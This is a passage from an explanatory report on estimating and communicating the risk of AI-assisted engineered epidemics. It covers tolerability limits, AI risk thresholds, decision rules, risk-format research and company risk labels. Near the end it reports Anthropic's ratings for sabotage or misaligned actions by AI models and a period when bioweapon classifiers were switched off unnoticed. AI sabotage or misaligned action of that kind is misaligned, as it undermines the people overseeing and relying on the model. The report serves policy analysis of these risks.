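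Righetti's estimate gives several points on an F-N curve. Under his range for the death toll, about 95% of epidemics kill more than 100,000 people, half kill more than 1 million and 5% kill more than 10 million. The third column shows these shares multiplied by the 1.05% annual probability with AI help.

| Deaths (N) | Limit at slope −1, per year | Lone-attacker epidemics with AI help, per year | Times over the limit |
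|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.5% | 500,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.05% | 500,000 |

The same estimate is well within HSE's limit for individual risk. HSE suggests that the public should not face more than a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death from an imposed hazard, or 100 micromorts, and treats one micromort as broadly acceptable. Righetti's median estimate of the risk with AI help is 1.7 micromorts. An analyst who reports only one of the two tests could make the risk look either almost negligible or far above what is tolerable.

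Statisticians have also criticised limit lines because a single point on a hazard's curve can make it fail. Suppose one plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people once in 9,000 years. The plant breaks the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, with 0.011 expected deaths a year. A second plant stays just below the line for every toll up to 1,000 and passes, although it has nearly seven times as many expected deaths, about 0.075 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, used a slope of −1 but told inspectors to rely mainly on expected deaths. Research had questioned whether regulators should give extra weight to large accidents.

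### Why a limit for one site may not fit the world

HSE warned that its guideline applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A pandemic is much less like an accident at a chemical plant than either of those.

The biggest problem is that the limit applies to each site. If the world had 10,000 industrial sites, all at the extended limit, the expected frequency of an accident with 100,000 deaths would be 10,000 × 1 in 10 million, or 0.1% a year. The 0.3% is only three times this total. This calculation is artificial because few industrial sites could kill 100,000 people, but it is also artificial to compare a risk from everyone in the world with the limit for one factory.

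The risk from natural disease also exceeds the extended limit. Marani and colleagues put the annual chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at 0.25%, and such an epidemic today would kill well over 10 million people. That chance is at least 2.5 million times the limit. Nobody decides whether to permit a natural epidemic, so a limit has to apply to something that a company or government controls, such as the risk that a new model adds.

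A local limit also reflects who bears the risk, who benefits and who can intervene. Canvey Island's neighbours faced the danger while the country gained fuel and jobs, and ministers could order changes at the site. For AI, the people at risk include billions who have no vote where developers are based. The figure of 30,000 shows how far an epidemic risk lies outside the range that industrial regulators normally consider, but it doesn't show that AI is 30,000 times too dangerous.

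### Proposed thresholds for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most have since set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed risk thresholds as a more direct approach. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a specified amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

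Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use a risk threshold to decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

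Righetti's model offers one way to convert a risk threshold into a gain in laboratory success. In the model, if AI raises science graduates' laboratory success rate by ten percentage points and changes nothing else, the annual probability of an epidemic rises by 0.4 points. A risk threshold of 0.1 points would therefore correspond to a gain of 2.5 points in laboratory success. The Active Site trial could not rule out a seven-point gain, so a company that adopted the 0.1-point threshold would have no practical way of showing that its AI model was below it.

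Other industries set numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures preventing an aircraft from flying and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An OECD article, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, reports a discussion among AI developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Some thought AI was too new and too general, and had too little accident data, for numerical limits. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss such limits. The *Reactor Safety Study* supports both sides, since its method proved valuable but its headline number was unreliable.

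Governments have also asked what limits people want. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts and ran a public consultation for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), because it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against setting thresholds only for sudden catastrophes such as biological attacks, since AI could also cause large-scale harm gradually.

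Company policies are still far from setting numerical limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on how well it had defined the risk it would accept. The developer's policy referred to "severe harm" without defining it. The reviewers recommended stating a maximum for each kind of risk, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly criticizes "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in policies on biological weapons, as too vague to enforce consistently.

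Companies also set thresholds in different units. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that outsiders could audit, with each company free to be stricter.

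A limit on added risk also needs a fixed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers measure "marginal risk", the difference a model makes, against inconsistent baselines. Suppose the limit is 0.2 percentage points and each developer compares its new model with the best one already available. Ten successive models could each add 0.1 points and pass, while the total risk rose by one percentage point. A fixed baseline, or a limit on the total risk from all developers, would prevent this, though someone would then have to divide the allowance among competitors.

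*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major government has yet chosen an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and argues that engineers and companies should not make that choice alone. It calls for public deliberation, like the processes that produced aviation's limit of one in a billion. Whoever sets a limit also has to decide how certain an estimate must be. If the limit were 1% a year, the low end of Righetti's interval with AI help would be within it, the median would be slightly above it, and the high end would be 13 times the limit.

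### Three kinds of decision rule

Suppose an AI model would add 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people on average. The model would therefore add 2,500 expected deaths a year. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve the added risk.

Under an expected-value rule, the developer compares costs with benefits. At $3 million per death, the safeguard prevents $3.75 billion of harm a year, so it is worth buying. The developer can release the model if its benefits exceed the safeguard's cost plus the remaining $3.75 billion of harm.

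A tolerability rule first sets a ceiling on the risk. If the ceiling is 0.02 points, the developer can't release the model even with the safeguard, because a risk of 0.05 points would remain. Even below the ceiling, British law requires operators of hazardous sites to reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's withdrawn guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit, which would justify spending up to $37.5 billion on this safeguard.

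A precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. For hazards that could spread through a whole system, Taleb and colleagues require evidence of no harm. The developer would have to show that the model did not add to the risk of catastrophe, which may be impossible for any capable model.

HSE combines the approaches because it sees weaknesses in each. Balancing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out moral objections to some hazards. A fixed limit can lead regulators to assume unrealistic worst cases and impose excessive costs. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would be absurd, since furniture makers don't need a drug factory's clean rooms. HSE therefore sets an upper limit for the worst risks and weighs costs against benefits below that limit.

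That combination suits AI-enabled epidemics fairly well. The ceiling prevents a developer from justifying a large risk to everyone by pointing to its own profits, and the cost test helps choose among safeguards. Precaution makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and waiting has few drawbacks, as may be true when a developer can finish testing a model before releasing its files. It offers less guidance when delay would also lead to deaths, for example because the same model would speed up vaccine research.

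### When a tiny probability could justify anything

The usual objection to expected value is that a large enough harm can outweigh any improbability. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to eight expected deaths. Including 10 quadrillion possible future people raises the figure to 10 million, about as many people as road crashes kill in eight years. Almost any sacrifice would then seem worthwhile if it slightly reduced the risk. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

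In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman found a related result for climate change, known as the "dismal theorem". Under certain assumptions about heavy tails and how much people value avoiding ruin, the expected loss is infinite, so no price is too high to prevent it. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Taleb and colleagues cite it as a reason to reject trade-offs when survival is at stake. But a society has only one budget for engineered diseases, nuclear war and asteroids, and a rule that puts no limit on spending gives it no way to choose between them.

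Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would avoid the problem, but the result depends on how an analyst divides up the risk. With a cut-off of one in a million, a 1-in-1,000 danger is left out entirely if the analyst splits it into 2,000 separate routes with a probability of one in two million each. A better approach is to ask what evidence supports the tiny number. If no evidence distinguishes one in a billion from one in a trillion, the expected deaths are equally arbitrary. The proposed remedy might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and an analyst who counts the speculative chance of the original danger has to count this one too.

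The objection is weak against the estimates for engineered epidemics. At a constant 0.3% a year, the chance of such an epidemic within a century is 26%, and people routinely insure against less likely losses. The objection does apply to the expected deaths from extinction or near-extinction, so an analyst should show the total with and without them. If a safeguard is worth its cost when the largest death toll considered is 10 million, the decision doesn't depend on the most speculative outcomes.

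Leaving out every speculative outcome would also be a mistake, because some of the worst possibilities may be ones nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The US terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack on Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to reveal neglected dangers and restrain exaggeration, since an underwriter can examine each step of a detailed scenario. They want the groups kept independent so that the people who invent a catastrophe don't also decide how likely it is.

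## Writing the number so that readers can use it

Most people who act on an estimate see only a sentence or a chart, not the model behind it. The same probability can seem larger or smaller depending on how it is presented. An annual probability of 0.3% can also be written as "1 in 333" or "30 in 10,000", or shown as three coloured squares in a grid of 1,000.

Nearly all the experiments on these formats come from medicine. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 466 findings from 161 articles published up to 2020. Diseases and side effects affect people one at a time, and their probabilities are usually higher than 0.3%, so the results are only an indirect guide to presenting the probability of a rare event that would affect millions of people at once.

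### Percentages, "1 in X" and fixed denominators

A risk tends to seem larger when people read it as "1 in X". This effect appeared in 16 of 22 findings reviewed by Ancker and colleagues. It is one of only three effects in their review with moderate or strong evidence of changing what people do or intend to do.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in a survey of 2,500 UK adults. Participants imagined learning their own chance of dying if they caught the disease, and rated it on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Each person saw five probabilities, all in the same format. The smallest was 0.1%.

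| Format | How 0.3% would look | Average rating, compared with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.3% | – |
| X in 100 | 0.3 in 100 | 11 points higher |
| X in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 13 points higher |
| 1 in X | 1 in 333 | 30 points higher |

Part of the difference between formats seems to come from seeing several numbers in a row. A 1% risk is written "1 in 100" in both the "X in 100" and "1 in X" formats, yet the group shown one format rated it very differently from the group shown the other. Among people who saw that number first, the difference disappeared. The difference may also be smaller for the smallest risks.

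Other researchers have found a more modest effect. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) called it a "smaller-than-you-think phenomenon" in the title of their re-examination. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *1-in-X bias*, compared pairs such as "1 in 12" and "3 in 36" in five experiments with 975 adults. The difference was 0.63 standard deviations when people rated the risk in words, but only 0.18 when they answered with a number. Nobody has a good explanation for the effect. Savadori (2025) tested two possibilities, that "1 in X" makes people empathise with the one victim and that the effect depends on how easily they can imagine the disease, and found support for neither.

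The effect may help explain why people give lower probabilities when they answer in the "1 in X" format. If "1 in 100" feels like a larger risk than 1%, someone who wants to convey a small risk will choose a larger X. But the effect can't explain most of the 600,000-fold gap in the 2022 public survey.

Researchers disagree about whether frequencies such as "3 in 1,000" are better than percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how doctors explain the risk of broken bones, says people consistently find frequencies easier. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) recommends "X in 100" even for low values, and advises against percentages. But Freeman and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding slightly higher with percentages, and Ancker and colleagues found no difference in how large the risk seemed. Some of the case for frequencies comes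 from tasks harder than reading a single number, such as working out what a positive test result means for a rare disease. With "0.3 in 100", readers also have to imagine a fraction of a case.

Freeman and colleagues recommend using mainly percentages, with a count out of 10,000 for balance. The fixed denominator is especially useful for comparing two risks, because the larger risk always has the larger number. Righetti's estimates become 15 in 10,000 at baseline and 105 in 10,000 with AI help. If they were written as "1 in 667" and "1 in 95", the larger risk would have the smaller number.

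The writer also has to say what the 10,000 are. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because only the first states the group and the period. The risk of confusion is greater with an epidemic, because many readers would take "30 in 10,000" to mean that 30 of every 10,000 people will die. The figure means that an epidemic happens in 30 of 10,000 possible versions of next year.

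Another reason to round Righetti's 1.05% is that extra digits may make a risk seem larger, although Ancker and colleagues found only one good study of this effect.

Listing the routes to a disaster can make the whole seem less likely. Karmarkar (2022) reported this "unlikelihood" bias in 13 experiments, and it persisted even when participants knew the total. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) gives the example of a 58% chance of infection from a flea bite, which seems smaller once people learn that one kind of flea accounts for 10%, another for 8%, and so on. Ingendahl and colleagues suspect that people misread the numbers. The same could happen with the arithmetic version of Righetti's model, where the risk with AI help is 0.24% from biology PhDs, 0.87% from science graduates and 0.26% from everyone else. Each figure is below 1%, but the total is 1.4%.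 A summary for the public should give the total and leave the breakdown to an appendix.

### Icon arrays, ladders and logarithmic scales

An icon array is a grid of small symbols in which the coloured ones represent the cases where the event happens. People usually judge a risk as smaller when they see it in a full grid than when they read it as a number. If the designer shows only the coloured symbols, the risk seems larger. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for both effects as strong. They also found that adding a full grid beside a frequency such as "4 in 100" does not change how large the risk seems.

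Showing a very small risk as a grid of dots takes a very large grid. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment run two days later, in which some participants had to scroll through a grid of a million dots, one of them red. On a scale from 0 to 1, the announcement increased aversion to the vaccine by 0.53 on average among people who saw the grid and 0.66 among those who didn't. A second experiment had nearly the same result, 0.52 against 0.63. Writing the risk as a percentage, a ratio or "six cases" made little difference.

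The red dot may not have mattered much. Fansher and colleagues suggest that scrolling past a million dots may have taught people how large a million is. A grid with 10,000 extra green dots for lives saved by the vaccine worked about as well.

Reassurance was reasonable for a rare side effect of a vaccine that saves lives, but it could mislead people about an epidemic. A grid of 1,000 possible years with three red squares shows how unlikely the event is but not that millions might die in each red year, so the death toll has to appear beside the grid.

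A risk ladder is a vertical scale with the risk marked on it, often alongside other risks. On a linear scale from 0 to 100%, drawn 10 centimetres high, 0.3% would be 0.3 millimetres from the bottom and 1.5% would be 1.5 millimetres, so both would be hard to see. A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold increase the same height. If it runs from 0.001% to 100% over the same height, 0.3% is 5 centimetres up and 1.5% is 6.4. Both are easy to see, but a risk of 0.3% looks middling and the fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5% looks slight.

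Studies of logarithmic ladders have mixed results. Ancker and colleagues found that these ladders make a risk seem larger than a plain number does, but the ladders in those studies also showed other risks, so the cause is unclear. Freeman and colleagues compared linear and logarithmic ladders directly for a 12% risk. The average ratings were 39 and 40 out of 100, with no significant difference in understanding or worry. Trust was slightly lower for the logarithmic version, but this could have been chance (p = 0.06 after correction). They also planned to test a 0.1% risk, where the two ladders look much less alike, but an error in one graphic spoiled that part of the study.

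Even regular users can misread logarithmic scales. Users of the European avalanche danger scale tend to underestimate how much danger increases from level to level because they miss that the growth is exponential, according to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites similar errors by experts reading such scales. The latter paper suggests that if each level is five times as likely as the one before, the levels should be labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

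For the public, a linear scale that stops at a sensible maximum is probably safer. A chart from 0 to 2% a year would clearly show the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%, provided a label gives the maximum and the reason for it.

### The length of the period

In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the risk of driving on a single trip and others the risk over a lifetime. The chance of dying on a single trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which seems too small to justify wearing a seat belt. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying was about 1 in 100, and the chance of a disabling injury was about 1 in 3. Of the people who read the lifetime figures, 39% expected to use seat belts more, compared with 10% of those who read the single-trip figures. In the lifetime group, 78% supported a compulsory seat-belt law, compared with 54% in the single-trip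 group.

The study measured what people said they would do, not whether they wore seat belts. It also doesn't show that stating a risk over a longer period is always better. A lifetime figure suits seat belts because wearing one is a lifelong habit and the risk of driving changes slowly, unlike the risk of AI-assisted attacks.

The period a probability covers should match the decision it informs. A company that expects to replace its model within a year needs the risk for that year. A legislature writing a law that will probably last ten years could use a ten-year figure, with the annual one beside it.

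"Once in 333 years" is a poor way to write 0.3% a year, because a reader may conclude that the danger is centuries away. In one study in Ancker and colleagues' review, adding "1 case per 3,500 years" to the description of a risk made it seem less threatening.

### Comparisons with familiar risks

People can barely tell small probabilities apart without other risks to compare them with. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) asked people to judge the risk of serious accidents at a chemical plant. Participants hardly distinguished a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million unless they had fairly rich information about other risks, such as fatal car accidents. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that readers need comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale, so that they can draw on their own feelings about each one.

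This is compatible with Ancker and colleagues' six findings that adding other risks did not change how large the main risk seemed. Comparisons may leave the average rating of one risk unchanged and still help people see that another risk is a hundred times smaller.

Comparisons with familiar risks are unreliable because people misjudge those risks too. In 1978, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how often Americans died of 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from rare and dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as diabetes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed around 15 times as many. A writer who says that a risk is "about the same as dying in a tornado" should also give the number for tornadoes.

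Readers may also resent the comparison. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Slovic wrote a manual for managers of chemical plants that ranked comparisons by how acceptable the public would find them. They put comparisons with an official standard, or of the same risk at two different times, near the top and comparisons with unrelated risks, such as smoking or driving, at the bottom. Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the ranking in 1990 by asking four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's own examples, and found no correlation between the predicted and actual ratings. People who live beside a plant and distrust its owner might react differently from volunteers reading a scenario, but the ranking still lacks good experimental support.

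There is some newer evidence against comparing a risk with unrelated ones. In interviews by Freeman and colleagues, people rejected comparisons of COVID-19 with most other causes of death and accepted only the comparison with seasonal influenza. Context can also influence readers more than the number does. In one experiment, participants rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with two health conditions as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man, because they relied on what they already believed about age and COVID-19.

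Other events that could affect the whole world are sensible comparisons for an engineered epidemic. Each figure below is the chance that the event happens anywhere on Earth in one year.

| Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Impact by an asteroid at least 140 metres across | 0.009% |
| Lone-attacker epidemic, baseline | 0.15% |
| Natural epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.25% |
| Lone-attacker epidemic, with AI help | About 1% |
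| Natural pandemic, from four in the past century | About 4% |

The events differ greatly in severity. A repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic would be far deadlier than the smallest epidemic that Righetti counts. A table like this can help readers judge how large the probability is, but it does not rank the events by harm.

### "5 times more likely"

In 2025, a news story about the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey ran under a headline that AI could make pandemics "5 times more likely". The survey's median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. Readers could not tell this from the headline, which would also fit a rise from 0.0003% to 0.0015% or from 10% to 50%.

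The survey covered only human-caused epidemics, so the word "pandemics" greatly overstates its result. If the yearly probability is about 4% for natural pandemics and 0.3% for human-caused ones, the total is roughly 4.3%. Raising the human-caused part to 1.5% brings the total to about 5.5%, so on these rough figures, pandemics of all kinds would become about 1.3 times as likely.

The headline also left out the condition, which was that AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

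An absolute figure can mislead too. Someone could play down the same result by saying that AI adds "only 1.2 percentage points", which sounds trivial to anyone who doesn't know that the event would kill at least 100,000 people. The safest form gives both probabilities, the period and the condition, as in "from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, if AI could do the following". Readers can then work out the ratio and the difference themselves.

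### Whether a range costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out the range because they fear seeming incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a fact such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. For that number, some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

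| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Estimate only | With a numerical range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| In the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly reduce trust, while the vague caveat reduced trust in both the number and its source. In a repeat of the experiment, the results for trust in the number held, but neither the range nor the caveat significantly reduced trust in the source.

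These were facts about the present, and people might react differently to uncertainty about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,309 people in the UK that tested ranges for both current and projected COVID-19 deaths. The ranges again had little effect on trust for either kind of figure. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

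Some studies, however, have found that stating uncertainty can lower trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States. Adding a margin of error made one version of the information seem less trustworthy in Norway but had no significant effect in the United States.

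A bigger gap in the evidence is that the ranges tested were much narrower than Righetti's. The unemployment range extends about 5% on either side of the estimate. Kerr and colleagues' larger study gave a range of 10% to 34% for the share of older patients who need hospital care, so the top was 3.4 times the bottom. Righetti's interval with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the top is nearly 90 times the bottom. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that people respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. An estimator might well lose some trust by publishing such a wide interval, but leaving it out would make readers more confident in the estimate than they should be.

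Explaining where the range comes from may help readers. *Conflictive Uncertainty* reports an experiment on medical advice in which people rated the credibility of sources that contradicted each other at 38 out of 100 on average, and that of sources giving ambiguous information at 49. Saying "experts disagree" may therefore reduce trust more than saying "the evidence fits anything from 0.15% to 13%". When experts do disagree, though, readers need to know, and the writer should say what they disagree about.

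### A poor statement and a better one

Here is a poor summary of Righetti's model, sentence by sentence. Every number in it comes from the model.

| Poor statement | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "AI will make a bioterrorist pandemic seven times more likely." | There is no starting figure, and "will" turns a condition into a prediction. |
| "The odds are now 1 in 95." | There is no period, and "now" implies that AI already meets the condition. "1 in X" tends to inflate the risk, and 95 is too precise. |
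| "On average, 14,000 people will die every year." | Readers will imagine a steady toll, when most years would have no deaths. The 14,000 is also a median, and the mean is probably several times higher. |
| "That is far fewer than die on the roads." | Road deaths are real and these are hypothetical. The comparison also hides the chance of millions of deaths at once. |
| "These figures are uncertain and could be higher or lower." | A vague caveat can lower trust, and it tells readers nothing about the range. |

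A better version is longer, mainly because it states the conditions.

| Better statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| "A 2025 model by Righetti estimates the chance that one person, or a group of up to five, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people." | This gives the source, the date, the event and whose actions count. |
| "Without new AI capabilities, the chance is about 0.15% a year. Out of 10,000 possible versions of next year, about 15 would include such an epidemic." | The percentage comes first, then a count that says what the 10,000 are. |
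| "The chance would be about 1% a year, or 100 in 10,000, if AI enabled another 10 in every 100 science graduates to do the laboratory work, helped to produce satisfactory attack plans, and nobody added safeguards." | Both risks have the same period and denominator. The condition is in the same sentence as the number, so it is harder to quote one without the other. |
| "A 2025 trial with novices found no clear gain in laboratory success, but it tested AI models that are now out of date." | Readers will want to know whether the condition has come true. |
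| "The model's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the new capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them, partly because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack." | The range is in numbers and has a reason. |
| "Eleven reviewers gave a median of 0.6% with the new capabilities." | A second opinion shows that the 1% is one estimate among several. |
| "Most years would pass without such an epidemic, but one would kill about 2.5 million people on average." | The probability and the death toll are separate, so readers can see that the event is both unlikely and very large. |

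Because the two ranges overlap, some readers may conclude that AI might make no difference. A longer document should explain that the same uncertain inputs raise or lower both figures together.

A writer with room for only one sentence could write, "In a 2025 model, the chance of a lone attacker starting a deadly epidemic is about 0.15% a year, or about 1% if AI gains certain abilities and nobody adds safeguards."

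Nobody has tested these statements on readers, and a writer should test any similar ones before publishing them. Freeman and colleagues asked participants how many people out of 10,000 would die, then marked the answers right or wrong. A writer could ask a few dozen people the equivalent question about an epidemic, and also ask whether the 1% describes the risk today. If many say yes to the second question, the sentence that states the condition needs rewriting.

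## Labels such as "low" and "very low" in official and company reports

In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk of its models helping someone obtain a known chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". In August it revised its estimate of the February risk to "low". Readers could tell that the new estimate was higher, but not whether it was twice as high or a hundred times as high.

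### Anthropic's labels in February and August

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats, two of which involve weapons. One is that individuals or small groups might obtain known weapons with AI help, and the other is that a better-resourced team might design novel weapons to do far more damage than COVID-19. The August labels below are as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

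| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage or other misaligned actions by AI models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |

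The label for known weapons changed because Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous biological answers, on its more capable models, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so nobody noticed the gap.

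Anthropic then used one of its models to search the contractors' messages. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic still raised the label, partly because the discovery made it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" existed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula represents this consideration as the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong.

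The label for misaligned actions also rose from "very low" to "low", but this time because Anthropic had become less certain rather than because a safeguard had failed. Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had reduced its confidence.

The label for novel weapons stayed the same even though Anthropic's view of its models changed. In February it judged that they could not "significantly help" a capable team develop such weapons. By August, The Next Web reports, it thought they might give such teams significant uplift. In May it had rewritten the threshold to require that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and it judged that its models did not meet the new version.

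Similarly, in February Anthropic was unsure whether its best models could significantly help people with basic technical training with known weapons. It later concluded that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, probably could, according to the summary *CB Threat Models*, but kept the label "very low but not negligible". These judgements are compatible because the label describes the risk that remains after safeguards. The label is therefore only as reliable as the safeguards, and the classifier gap was still open or had only just been found.

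### What "low" measures

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but neither the summary nor the two weapons assessments in the February report gave a probability for "low" or "very low". Anthropic cited Righetti's model as evidence that AI could materially raise the risk, but it did not adopt the model's figures or offer its own.

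It is also unclear whether the labels refer to probability or to expected harm. In February Anthropic described novel weapons as substantially harder to make than known ones and called the whole sequence of events needed for a catastrophe "highly unlikely", yet it gave novel weapons the higher label. It may have been allowing for the larger possible death toll, for its greater uncertainty, or for safeguards that did not yet cover all the relevant uses. Readers have to guess which explanation is right, and each would lead to a different response.

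Anthropic also applied each weapons label to two quantities: the risk that its own models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If five developers each added 0.01 percentage points a year, the total would be 0.05 points, so "very low" could describe both quantities only if it covered at least a fivefold range.

The August report did include some numbers for novel weapons, which Mowshowitz sets out. Anthropic put the chance that a given state or group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives

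0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500

for each state or group. The overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times higher, which would fit about ten states or groups. The range is equivalent to 0.0005% to 0.2% a year, so the high end is 400 times the low end.

These figures describe how likely the threat is and do not define "low". They are still much more useful than the label "low, with substantial uncertainty", because critics can make specific objections to each one. Mowshowitz objects that 1–10% for an attempt looks too low, since Anthropic itself thinks secret weapons programmes probably exist. He also objects that accidental releases have happened before.

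### OpenAI and Google label capabilities

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk. The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and uses "High" and "Critical" to describe what a model can do rather than its risk. A model has High capability in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice who is trying to create a known threat. OpenAI decides separately whether its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

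Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in much the same way. It defines "critical capability levels", and the company reports whether a model has reached one. For biological and other unconventional weapons, the level depends on whether the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The definition therefore refers to risk, but the published yes-or-no result doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

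One model could therefore be "High" under OpenAI's policy and "very low" risk under Anthropic's without any disagreement between the companies, because OpenAI rates the model before safeguards and Anthropic rates the risk that remains after them. A journalist who quoted the two labels side by side would make OpenAI's model look far more dangerous.

### Whether the evidence supports the label

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed one of the February labels in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had called the risk from automated research "very low", partly because of a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Claude Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

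METR thought this was weak evidence. The sample was small, people find such questions hard to answer accurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the label if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

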